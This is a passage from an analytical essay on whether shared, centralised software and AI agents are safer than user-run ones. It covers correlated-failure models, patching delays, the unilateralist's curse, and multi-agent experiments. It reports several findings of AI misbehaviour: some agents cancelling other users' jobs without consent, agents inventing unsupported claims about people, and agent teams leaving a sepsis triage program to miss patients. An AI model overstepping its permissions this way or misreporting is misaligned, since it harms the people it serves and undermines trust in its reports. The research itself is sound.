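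If harm instead grows with the square of the number of victims, losing 100 calendars is 100 times as bad as losing ten. Expected harm with the provider is then 0.01 × 1,000² = 10,000. For self-run systems, it is the variance of the number of victims plus the square of the mean, or 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97 + 30² ≈ 929, which is less than a tenth as much. The two designs have equal expected harm when harm grows with roughly the 1.3rd power of the number of victims, so a fairly mild aversion to large failures is enough to reverse the answer.

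Harm might grow faster than the number of victims partly because repairs have to queue. If technicians can restore ten systems a day, thirty failures scattered over the year cause about thirty days of downtime in total. If 1,000 systems fail together, the average wait is about 50 days and total downtime is about 50,000 days. *Correlated failures, diversification and information security risk* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) uses a queueing model to study this effect in a company's network. Machines with the same software share vulnerabilities, so they fail together and take longer to repair. A company that considers only the convenience of compatible software will therefore buy too much of the same software. Diversity also has costs, and in the model its benefits outweigh them only under certain conditions.

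The thousandth person whose diary leaks is probably hurt about as much as the first. For most privacy breaches, it therefore seems better to assume that total harm grows in proportion to the number of people affected. For outages, it seems better to assume that harm grows faster than that.

A provider can also avoid failing all at once by dividing its customers into isolated groups. With ten groups, each with its own 1% chance of failure, the expected number of victims is still 10, but expected squared harm falls from 10,000 to 1,090. That is nearly as good as 1,000 separate owners. The groups are not isolated, however, if one administrator's password or one faulty update can reach all ten.

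### When separate copies share a fault

The figure of 929 depends on self-run systems failing independently. Engineers have long worried about this assumption, especially in nuclear power, where safety depends on backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling common-cause failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975.

Suppose a reactor has two pumps and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a design error, both fail about one time in 1,000. This calculation uses the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures with a common cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a technical manual, calls it the most basic model of common-cause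 failure. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group.

In the calendar example, suppose there is also a yearly chance *q* that a single flaw takes down all 1,000 self-run copies. Expected squared harm becomes 1,000,000*q* + 929(1 − *q*). This reaches the provider's 10,000 when *q* is about 0.9%, only slightly below the provider's 1% chance of total failure. When large failures matter most, the small independent failures add little to expected harm, so the safer design is the one less likely to fail everywhere at once.

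If each self-run system's total chance of failure stays at 3%, its advantage disappears once about 32% of that risk comes from the common cause. But the beta-factor model overstates the risk from the common cause if different versions or settings protect some copies.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the classic statement of this problem for software, is about machines that users ran themselves. Geer and colleagues warned that nearly all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows, so one worm could spread through them with little guesswork about its next target. They distinguish redundancy from diversity, since a spare computer protects against random faults but not against an attack that can reach the spare too. Many owners had also stopped installing patches, and the fix for the Slammer worm was six months old when the worm struck.

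A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance published the report, but the argument doesn't depend on who sells the software. Peter Gutmann, one of the report's contributors, told the NZ Herald, "If everyone was using Linux we'd have the same problem." Linux is free software that anybody can change, so a program can have decentralised code and hosting and still be a monoculture.

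Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in government or a critical industry, and thought this would remove the risk of monoculture. In the calendar model, this limit only halves the risk. If two programs have 500 users each, and each program has its own shared flaw, self-running can tolerate a yearly chance of about 1.7% per flaw instead of 0.9%. More programs would reduce the risk further, provided their flaws were separate.

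An AI model is another component that many systems may share. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve simulate groups of AI agents and calculate how much money per agent would cover losses in 99% of cases. A single agent needs $2,245. In a group of 256 independent agents, each needs only $153 because losses average out across the group. If all 256 share one underlying model, each needs $782, about five times as much as the independent agents. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their inputs are illustrative.

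They also assume that attackers choose their targets. The reward for breaking a shared model grows with the number of agents that use it, but the effort needed to find a flaw may not. This is a problem for the calendar model, which keeps the chance of failure fixed however popular a program becomes. A successful decentralised program would attract more attackers, just as a successful provider does.

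Writing the program several times may not make failures independent either. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training misread the same instructions in the same way. Hatton later showed that several versions could still improve reliability, even with imperfect diversity.

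*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that programs from different organisations could become more alike if similar AI systems write most software. It also suggests that telling the systems to vary their work might be enough to prevent this. Depending on whether that works, a million people's AI-written calendar programs might have different vulnerabilities or share the same ones.

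Users have little reason to solve this problem themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off because everyone's mistakes coincide. Similarly, a popular calendar program may be the best choice for each user, while almost all of the harm from enlarging the monoculture falls on others.

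### Five days after a flaw becomes known

Suppose developers publish a fix for a serious flaw, and attackers have a working exploit five days later. The central provider applies the fix for all its customers after one day. Owners of self-run copies install it after delays that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. On day 5, e^(−5/30), or about 85%, of self-run copies are still unpatched, while none of the provider's customers are exposed.

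Five days is a reasonable assumption. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the time available for dealing with a disclosed flaw had already shrunk to days in some cases. For only 10% of copies to be open on day 5, owners would have to patch within about two days on average. But if the exploit arrives within hours, the provider's customers are exposed too.

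The share of copies still open also depends on how much the delay varies between owners. Suppose that 80% of owners turn on automatic updates and take two days on average, while the other 20% take 142 days. The overall average is still 30 days, but only 26% of copies are open on day 5. After 90 days, 11% are still open, against 5% in the simple exponential case. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) found similar long tails in the times that open-source projects took to fix 4,410 flaws, and an exponential curve fitted those times badly. They cover only the writing of fixes, and owners then take more time to install them.

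Automatic updates could reduce the delay in fixing self-run software, but they give back some of the control that self-running was meant to provide and create a new common cause of failure. If an update is faulty and its makers withdraw it after one day, a provider that updates everyone immediately has already harmed all its customers. With the 30-day exponential delay, only about 3% of self-run copies have installed it by then. Either design can limit the harm by sending an update to a small group first, but this leaves everyone else open to the original flaw a little longer.

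AI may speed up both attack and defence. Yun and colleagues model this as a race in which each flaw ends up either patched or exploited. In their example without AI, five flaws appear per unit of time and attackers exploit 2.06 of them. If AI quadruples the rates at which flaws appear, attackers act and defenders patch, attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. That is still about 41% of flaws, so the rise comes from the assumption that flaws appear four times as fast. If defenders don't speed up but the other two rates still quadruple, attackers exploit 13.23 flaws, or about 66%. A provider with good AI tools is closer to the case where defenders keep pace, and the owner of a forgotten home server is closer to the case where they don't.

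Slow patching is even worse if attackers copy one another. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a growing population of attackers for each unpatched flaw, and finds that the expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. If patching delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, the expected number becomes infinite when attacks on an open flaw double faster than about every 21 days. Real attackers eventually run out of victims, so an infinite result means that the number of machines, rather than patching, limits the damage.

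### Does more effort help attackers or defenders?

Defenders would have less to patch in a hurry if they found flaws before attackers did. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both sides search harder. Let a system contain *N* flaws, and let the attacker and defender find *A* and *D* of them at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows is

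min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

If a piece of software has ten flaws and an attacker and a defender each find one at random, the attacker knows of 0.9 flaws, on average, that the defender doesn't. This rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because they can use flaws the defender has missed, and later helps defenders, who eventually miss none.

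Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern is common, but it requires that a defender can make any single point safe and, with enough effort, cover every point. They doubt that missile defence can cover every point, since interceptors can get in one another's way.

For software, the model's result depends on the supply of flaws being limited. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, and Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that in the long run defenders must find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) directly challenges the assumption of a limited supply, claiming a formal proof that code contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. But even an endless supply might not matter much if the remaining flaws became too hard for anyone to find.

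The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that one AI system found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61% in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. If the defender in the ten-flaw example does as well and the attacker has an equally good tool, the attacker can use about 3.0 flaws when the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both run the same tool and it finds the same flaws, the attacker can use only the 1.6 that the defender found but failed to patch. Similarity between the two sides' searches therefore protects the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe also found, even though similarity between systems spreads failures.

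In their model, however, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender discovers it. This is nearly true for a provider that updates all its users within a day. With self-run software, finding all ten flaws protects only the copies whose owners have installed the fixes, and publishing a fix can show attackers where to look. AI that finds flaws therefore benefits central providers sooner, unless decentralised projects also make updates quick and easy to install. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses the related case of "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt defences while attackers get better tools.

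The balance between attackers and defenders isn't permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it depends partly on who has access to models, what funders support and what standards exist. Defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they use it.

### When one holder is enough

The tools modelled so far have been calendars, whose failures harm the people who use them. With other tools, such as an AI model that can help make a pathogen, one person could do enormous damage. If each holder of such a tool has an independent 0.1% chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of *N* holders does so is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 0.5% for five holders and 63% for 1,000.

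The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, though there the holders mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine people who each estimate the value of an action and take it if their estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and their errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%, because the most optimistic person determines whether the action happens.

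Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should share information, raise their own threshold for acting, or defer to the group. In their simulations, a majority vote works well, and so does letting the tallest person decide, which works almost as well as their more elaborate method of adjusting each person's threshold. Height has nothing to do with judgement, so the gain comes entirely from having one decision instead of many. This supports making a single decision about each dangerous release, but a vote among independent developers would serve as well as a company's chief executive, if the developers could enforce it.

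The curse also applies when any one party can block something good. Under Buterin's proposed pause on large-scale computing, a refusal by any one of the three signing bodies would be enough to cause a pause. If each body had an independent 10% chance of refusing wrongly, the chance of a mistaken pause would be about 27%.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the historical objection that many people who acted against the judgement of their peers did a lot of good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, makes this its main point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have helped to offset excessive deference in the past. The objection has force for most software, where a bad release does limited harm and good ones can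 make up for it, but much less for a tool whose worst use could kill millions.

The 63% figure assumes that holders choose independently. Holders who share information or values will tend to make the same choice, which lowers the chance that at least one misuses the tool. If all 1,000 would act alike, that chance is only 0.1%. Correlation therefore reduces the risk here, where a single misuse is the danger, even though it increases the risk that all the calendars fail together.

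The first five holders may also be carefully chosen professionals, while some of the 1,000 strangers may have sought the tool because they want to misuse it. But a small group can lose control of the tool. If there is a 10% chance that it leaks from the five holders to 1,000 other people, the chance of misuse rises from 0.5% to nearly 7%. Most of the danger then comes from the leak, so better security would help more than reducing the number of holders from five to four.

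### What extra funding changes

A safer design is not automatically worth funding. The value of an intervention can be written as

value = (adoption it causes × reduction in expected harm per adopter) − side effects.

Suppose a grant pays for a self-run calendar that 500 organisations adopt, and each adoption reduces expected harm by $50 a year. The grant also has side effects that cost $2,000 a year, perhaps because it takes programmers away from fixing something else. If 400 of the organisations would have switched anyway, to this calendar or a similar one, the grant caused only 100 adoptions. Its value is then 100 × $50 − $2,000 = $3,000 a year. Counting all 500 adoptions would give $23,000.

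The other 400 don't count because they would have switched without the grant. If all 500 would have switched anyway, the grant has done $2,000 of harm a year, however good the calendar is. Funding can still be useful by changing the timing, which is the main aim of differential technology development. Bringing 500 adoptions forward by two years is worth 500 × 2 × $50 = $50,000 before side effects, even if the final number of users is the same.

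Successfully promoting decentralised software may also increase harm. With proportional harm, the original calendar figures imply that each organisation that leaves the provider has an extra 2% chance of becoming a victim each year.

With squared harm, the benefit of another organisation moving depends on how many have already moved. If self-run systems fail independently of one another and of the provider, the first 100 of the 1,000 customers to leave reduce expected harm from 10,000 to about 8,170, while the last 100 increase it by about 20. If self-run copies also have a 1% yearly chance of failing together, an even split between the two designs reduces expected harm to about 5,400, roughly half of what either design gives alone. Someone who wants to limit large failures may therefore have good reason to speed up decentralised software now, without wanting it to replace central providers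 entirely.

### The inputs that decide the answer

The table gives the inputs that matter most and the points at which they change the answer in these examples.

| Input | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|
| How fast harm grows with the number of victims | Self-running wins above about the 1.3rd power, if failures are independent |
| Yearly chance that one fault hits every self-run copy | The provider wins above about 0.9%, if harm is squared |
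| Isolation between a provider's customers | Ten isolated groups remove most of the provider's disadvantage |
| Delay before owners install fixes | An average of about two days leaves 10% of copies open on day 5 |
| Chance that a restricted tool leaks | A 10% chance raises the risk of misuse from 0.5% to nearly 7% |
| Adoption that funding causes | At $50 per adopter, fewer than 40 extra adopters don't cover the side effects |

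The chance of a fault that hits everyone is probably the hardest of these to measure. A system with a 1% yearly chance of total failure has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a system with a 3% yearly chance still has a 74% chance. Ten years without a total failure are therefore weak evidence about which system is safer, and researchers have to look for indirect evidence in partial failures, near misses and the components that supposedly separate systems share.

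## Experiments comparing one shared system with many user-controlled ones

Simple models depend on numerical inputs, and researchers have begun to measure a few of these for AI agents. They give the same work to one agent that serves a whole group and to several agents that each serve one person, then compare the results. So far the single agent usually does better. Much of its advantage seems to come from seeing everyone's requests together and having clear priorities, and separate agents can often match it when given good rules.

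### One agent for everybody, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closest to testing this directly. They built 77 scenarios in which several people want something from a shared resource that cannot satisfy them all. In one arrangement, a single coordinator receives everybody's requests. In another, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message one another. In the third, each person has their own agent, but the agents cannot message one another. The scenarios cover four settings, each tested with up to five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. They ran most scenarios 20 times per arrangement.

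In the first setting, between four and sixteen researchers share one night's budget for running AI models. For example, four researchers have queued 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia writes that her jobs are evidence for an executive review on Monday, and Rosa writes that Friday would be fine for hers. An agent that reads both messages can easily tell that Rosa should wait. Four agents that read one message each have to find this out by asking, while the jobs are already using up the budget.

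Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of its finished jobs as a share of the best possible total. With Opus 5, separate agents reached 30% of the optimum and the coordinator reached 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. When the separate agents could not message one another, they reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For one of the GPT models, participation fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. But if every agent leaves the problem to the others, the team will overspend a shared budget.

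The system let any agent cancel any job, and the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Cancelling Rosa's job may well be best for the group, but her own agent is much less useful to her if Omar's agent can cancel her work without asking. A rule that only owners can cancel jobs would protect her, though it might lower the group's score.

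In the other settings, the gap was smaller or had different causes. In one, four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, but the test machines cannot check them all in time. In another, a fully booked clinic must fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. A run counts as a success for a patient only if the clinic sees them by their deadline and rebooks whoever lost the slot. The table gives averages for the two Claude models, as percentages of the best achievable result.

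| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the clinic, the coordinator had a larger advantage when the facts about a patient arrived in separate calls. For example, an elderly man rings to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter rings about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on a new medicine, which makes the test urgent. When facts were scattered like this, one GPT-5.6 model succeeded 92.6% of the time as a coordinator and 56.9% of the time with separate agents. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the success rates were 96.8% and 92.8%.

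Opus 5's separate agents failed for a different reason. In 80% of the scattered cases they missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the agents often booked the patient for a later day because they would not displace a routine appointment. Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time with a message channel and 81.0% without one. Those without one could still read the shared patient notes, which may have been enough.

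In the last setting, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip. In one case, Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note asking his colleagues not to spend their shared dinner budget on special dishes for him, because he wants only two plain side dishes. The coordinator honoured requests like this about twice as often as separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order had read it in only 47 to 67% of runs. It had often paid before opening its messages.

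The coordinator in the meal scenario could also read everyone's notes about their food and health, whereas each separate agent could read only its own user's. That access probably made the coordinator's job easier, but keeping such notes away from a central system is one of the main reasons people give for wanting their own agents. Some of the coordinator's advantage may therefore come from users giving up privacy, and the scores don't account for that loss.

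### Rules for separate agents

Paliskara and colleagues tried simple remedies. In the clinic, they gave each separate agent three more instructions: do not offer an urgent patient any alternative to a same-day visit, act on information about a patient even if it comes from someone else, and make the booking before ending the call. Success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

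The experiment shows that a clinic can get excellent results from separate agents if it can tell all of them how to behave. It leaves open whether separate agents with good instructions are better than a coordinator, because the coordinator did not receive those instructions. All three sets of instructions that the researchers tried included the rule against alternatives to a visit today, and with Opus 5 all three gave nearly the same result. A coordinator might have gained from the same rule.

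For the shared computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. Every version of the lead, even those that could only give advice, improved the score at every team size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This comparison is also uneven, because every lead was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told only "Do your best for everyone".

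In the hardest software-release scenario, adding a lead with no guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, but with every agent told the release manager's order of priority, the team scored 97%. These figures come from few runs (five for the 97% result), and the same instruction helped Sonnet 5 less. Still, they suggest that separate agents can do without a lead if they agree on what matters most.

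For group meals and trips, the most useful remedy was a check in the shared ordering system that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs, 45.5% succeeded with no change, 47.4% when only a lead could pay, and 73.1% with the check. The check needs no access to private notes and does not decide what anyone should eat. It resembles a federated calendar server that settles clashes over the meeting room but leaves each organisation in charge of its own diary.

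Users can workably control their own agents while a small shared system enforces a few rules. Somebody still has to run that system and get everyone to use it, which is easy inside a clinic or company but much harder among strangers' agents. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared systems that arise on their own may not have a lead or written guidance.

### A coordinator with no interests of its own

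The main limit of *Worse Together* is that its coordinator has nothing to gain. It sells no advertising, takes no commission from the restaurant, and has no reason to favour one researcher over another or to please a government. The case for user-controlled agents rests on the prediction that a company's agent will favour the company when its interests conflict with the user's. The experiment removes that conflict by design, so it tests coordination but provides no evidence about abuse of power.

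The results can still be used to estimate how much value a self-interested coordinator would have to divert before people did better with their own agents. With the shared budget and Opus 5, a coordinator could divert just over half of the value it produces and still leave the group with the 30% that separate agents achieved. For the software release, it could divert about 12%. In the clinic, if only the separate agents have the improved instructions, they do better even when the coordinator diverts nothing. These thresholds count only the value of finished work, not the harm from surveillance or from becoming dependent on a provider that may behave worse later.

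The scenarios may also somewhat favour the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed in about 80% of cases. They wanted tasks that one agent could do, so that any shortfall would reflect poor coordination. This is a sensible way to isolate the problem, but it makes the size of the gap a poor guide to ordinary work, some of which will be too much for a single agent.

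Separate agents were not especially honest with one another either. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs with group orders and bookings, an agent made a claim about a person that nothing it had read supported. The researchers used another AI model to identify these claims and did not check its judgements against people's. They also did not show that the claims caused the poor results. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but real users will sometimes tell theirs to.

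### Separate owners, identical choices

An agent's behaviour depends on its model and on what it reads. If a thousand people own agents that run the same model and receive the same news, separate ownership does nothing to make those agents behave differently. Decentralisers often hope that separately owned agents will make different mistakes, as separate people do, but that would require the agents to run different models or read different things.

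*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studies this with a commuting game. Every day, fifty agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. An even split gives the lowest average, 60 minutes. Each agent sees a public bulletin and its own travel times for the past five days.

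When the bulletin named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently because each avoided the other road in case everyone else took it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did. All ten simulated populations were still stuck in this pattern after 100 days.

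The complete jam did not occur with every model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it made both more likely to avoid the recommended road. Letting the original model reason before answering reduced the average to between 70 and 75 minutes. But newer models are not reliably better at this, since one of them, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

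People played the game well. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 of them, in twelve groups of 20, and their journeys averaged about 62 minutes whether the bulletin gave the tip and warning or just the previous day's travel times. Some people habitually took the road that had been emptier and others habitually avoided it, so their choices roughly cancelled out. The agents behaved much more uniformly. Under the warning, 98 out of 100 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

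Another 240 people played alongside agents. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to use the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If the same thing happened on real roads, people who let an agent choose their route would do worse than those who chose for themselves, even if nobody had attacked or corrupted the agents.

The game may exaggerate the problem, since every agent was told to consider how others might react. In a later experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the same researchers (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) dropped the warning and gave agents only correct information about what was available. The agents submitted jobs to two servers, one of which had broken down and recovered. In the decisive round, nine agents each had one unfinished job. The recovered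 server could process six jobs and the other two, so the group could finish eight.

After learning that the larger server worked again, four of the five models sent all or nearly all their requests to it. They finished about six jobs and left the smaller server idle. The fifth, a Gemini model, chose the smaller server more often and finished 4.88 jobs on average. Nine agents would finish 7.40 jobs on average if each independently picked the larger server with a probability of 74%. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing did not solve the problem.

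These agents could not see one another's choices, so they were not copying each other. If a model picks the larger server 99% of the time when it reads a given text, nine separate agents using that model will nearly always all pick it after reading that text. This differs a little from the common-cause failures in the calendar models, where one fault breaks every copy. Here nothing has broken, and each choice looks reasonable by itself, so testing one agent at a time would reveal no fault.

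Agents can finish more jobs when each reads something different. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without explaining what it was for. The number of finished jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.38 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 for the Gemini model. To test whether the differences between agents mattered, and not just the presence of a number, the researchers distributed one set of numbers in two ways. Sol finished 5.12 jobs when all nine agents in a group had the same number and 7.25 when they had different numbers, although the overall share of requests going to each server hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing the larger server whatever number it received.

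User-controlled agents would read different things, because their owners have different diaries, budgets and habits. These differences help only if they affect the agents' decisions. The commuting agents had different travel histories and different attitudes to delay, and they still crowded onto one road. Agents running different models might spread out more, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models. Testing such groups is probably the most useful experiment still to do for anyone who wants to promote decentralised software, because it would show how much of the benefit comes from separate ownership and how much from a choice of models.

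Central ownership would not prevent the jam either, if a company gave each of a million customers an agent running the same model and sent them all the same traffic bulletin. A system that assigns places, or at least sends different people different advice, would prevent it. The average was 65 minutes when only five of 20 agents received the warning and the rest received ordinary traffic figures, compared with 71 when none received the warning and 95 when all did. Ezaki and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, an AI coordinator that assigns each job to a server, and they propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program. If the simple program does as well, the group needs only a queue, which requires much less power over people's affairs than an agent that acts for all of them.

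Crowding also does no harm if there is room for everyone. In the server experiment, the loss disappeared when only six jobs remained or when the agents had one more round to finish. The risk is therefore greatest when people cannot wait for something scarce, such as hospital appointments or roads during an evacuation.

### When nobody checks the whole

Teams that share one owner and one goal can have a problem similar to the low participation in the shared-budget teams, so different owners with different aims may not fully explain it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

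One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs.

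With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's safety when it works alone is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a team, as is its team performance on a different task.

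Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tended to finish their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program on patient records. When they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. This association does not prove the cause, and it was weaker for the news task.

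Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it. Teams with both generally came close to or exceeded the single agent's results. The experiments used only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

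This evidence concerns systems with many agents rather than many owners. A central provider that builds its service from specialised agents could have the same problem, and its customers might never find out. But the provider can appoint a safety lead with authority over the whole service, whereas independent operators would have to let an outsider change their systems. In a federated calendar, for example, each organisation's server might work as intended while the combined system double-books an operating theatre. Separate owners can agree on a specification quite easily, but giving one party the authority to fix everyone's software would take away much of the control they wanted.

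### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

Experiments on the abuse of power are harder to arrange, since researchers can't randomly assign some companies to exploit their users. But they can take one layer of a service out of a company's control and see what changes. Several have done this with social media feeds, using browser extensions, which are small programs added to a web browser. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method, describes how an extension captures the posts that the platform sends, reorders or edits them, and displays the result in the usual page. The platform still hosts the posts and accounts, but it no longer decides what appears at the top.

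Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, published in *Science* in 2025). Three days of ordinary use were followed by seven days of changed feeds. An AI model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut the number they saw by 91%, and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

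Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest) degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. But the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

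*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a larger and longer trial, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. For up to six months around the same election, the extension gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

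These experiments provide limited support for user-controlled interfaces. They show that outsiders can replace a platform's ranking without its permission, keep the replacement running for months, and slightly improve how people feel about their opponents. They also suggest that the details of the ranking matter more than just removing the platform's algorithm. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one and found no change in hostility toward opponents.

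But researchers designed or selected the new rankings and assigned them to users at random, so the trials measured the rankings' effects without showing which ones people would choose. People may not choose the safer ones. In the larger trial, adding posts from reliable news sources reduced hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, but people also reported worse experiences on the platforms, and many might have switched that ranking off if given the choice. Moving constructive posts up and insulting ones down reduced hostility by nearly as much, with no significant fall in reported experience, so the rankings people prefer can sometimes also be safer.

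Some tools already give users control over their feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a system that let people reorder their feeds by any of 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. On Bluesky, users can choose feeds made by third parties, and *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. Its makers designed it to support randomised trials but had not yet run any. They expect the results to be hard to generalise because Bluesky's users are unusual.

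The platforms also kept much of the control. An extension can reorder only the posts it receives, and Piccardi and colleagues had to borrow hostile posts from other participants' feeds because they had no access to all of X's posts. Neither trial could change feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. Users whose feeds were reordered also had to trust at least one operator besides the platform. In the X experiment, the extension sent each person's feed to the researchers' server for scoring, and some rankings in the larger trial relied on AI services from Google or OpenAI.

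Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because people would then share calmer posts with one another and writers would have a reason to produce them. If they are right, a central provider could do more good or more harm than many separate extensions, depending on its motives. In the X experiment, adding about eleven hostile posts a day made people feel colder towards the other party within a week, and nearly three-quarters of all participants reported no effect on their experience of the site.

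## Security and abuse in software that users run themselves

Nobody attacked the agents in those experiments. Outside the laboratory, anyone who runs their own software also faces thieves, vandals and extortionists, and most of the evidence on self-run software consists of records of the flaws these attackers exploit. A flaw enters those records only if somebody looks for it and reports it, so a famous new program gets far more reports than an obscure one that may be less secure.

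### An agent on the owner's computer

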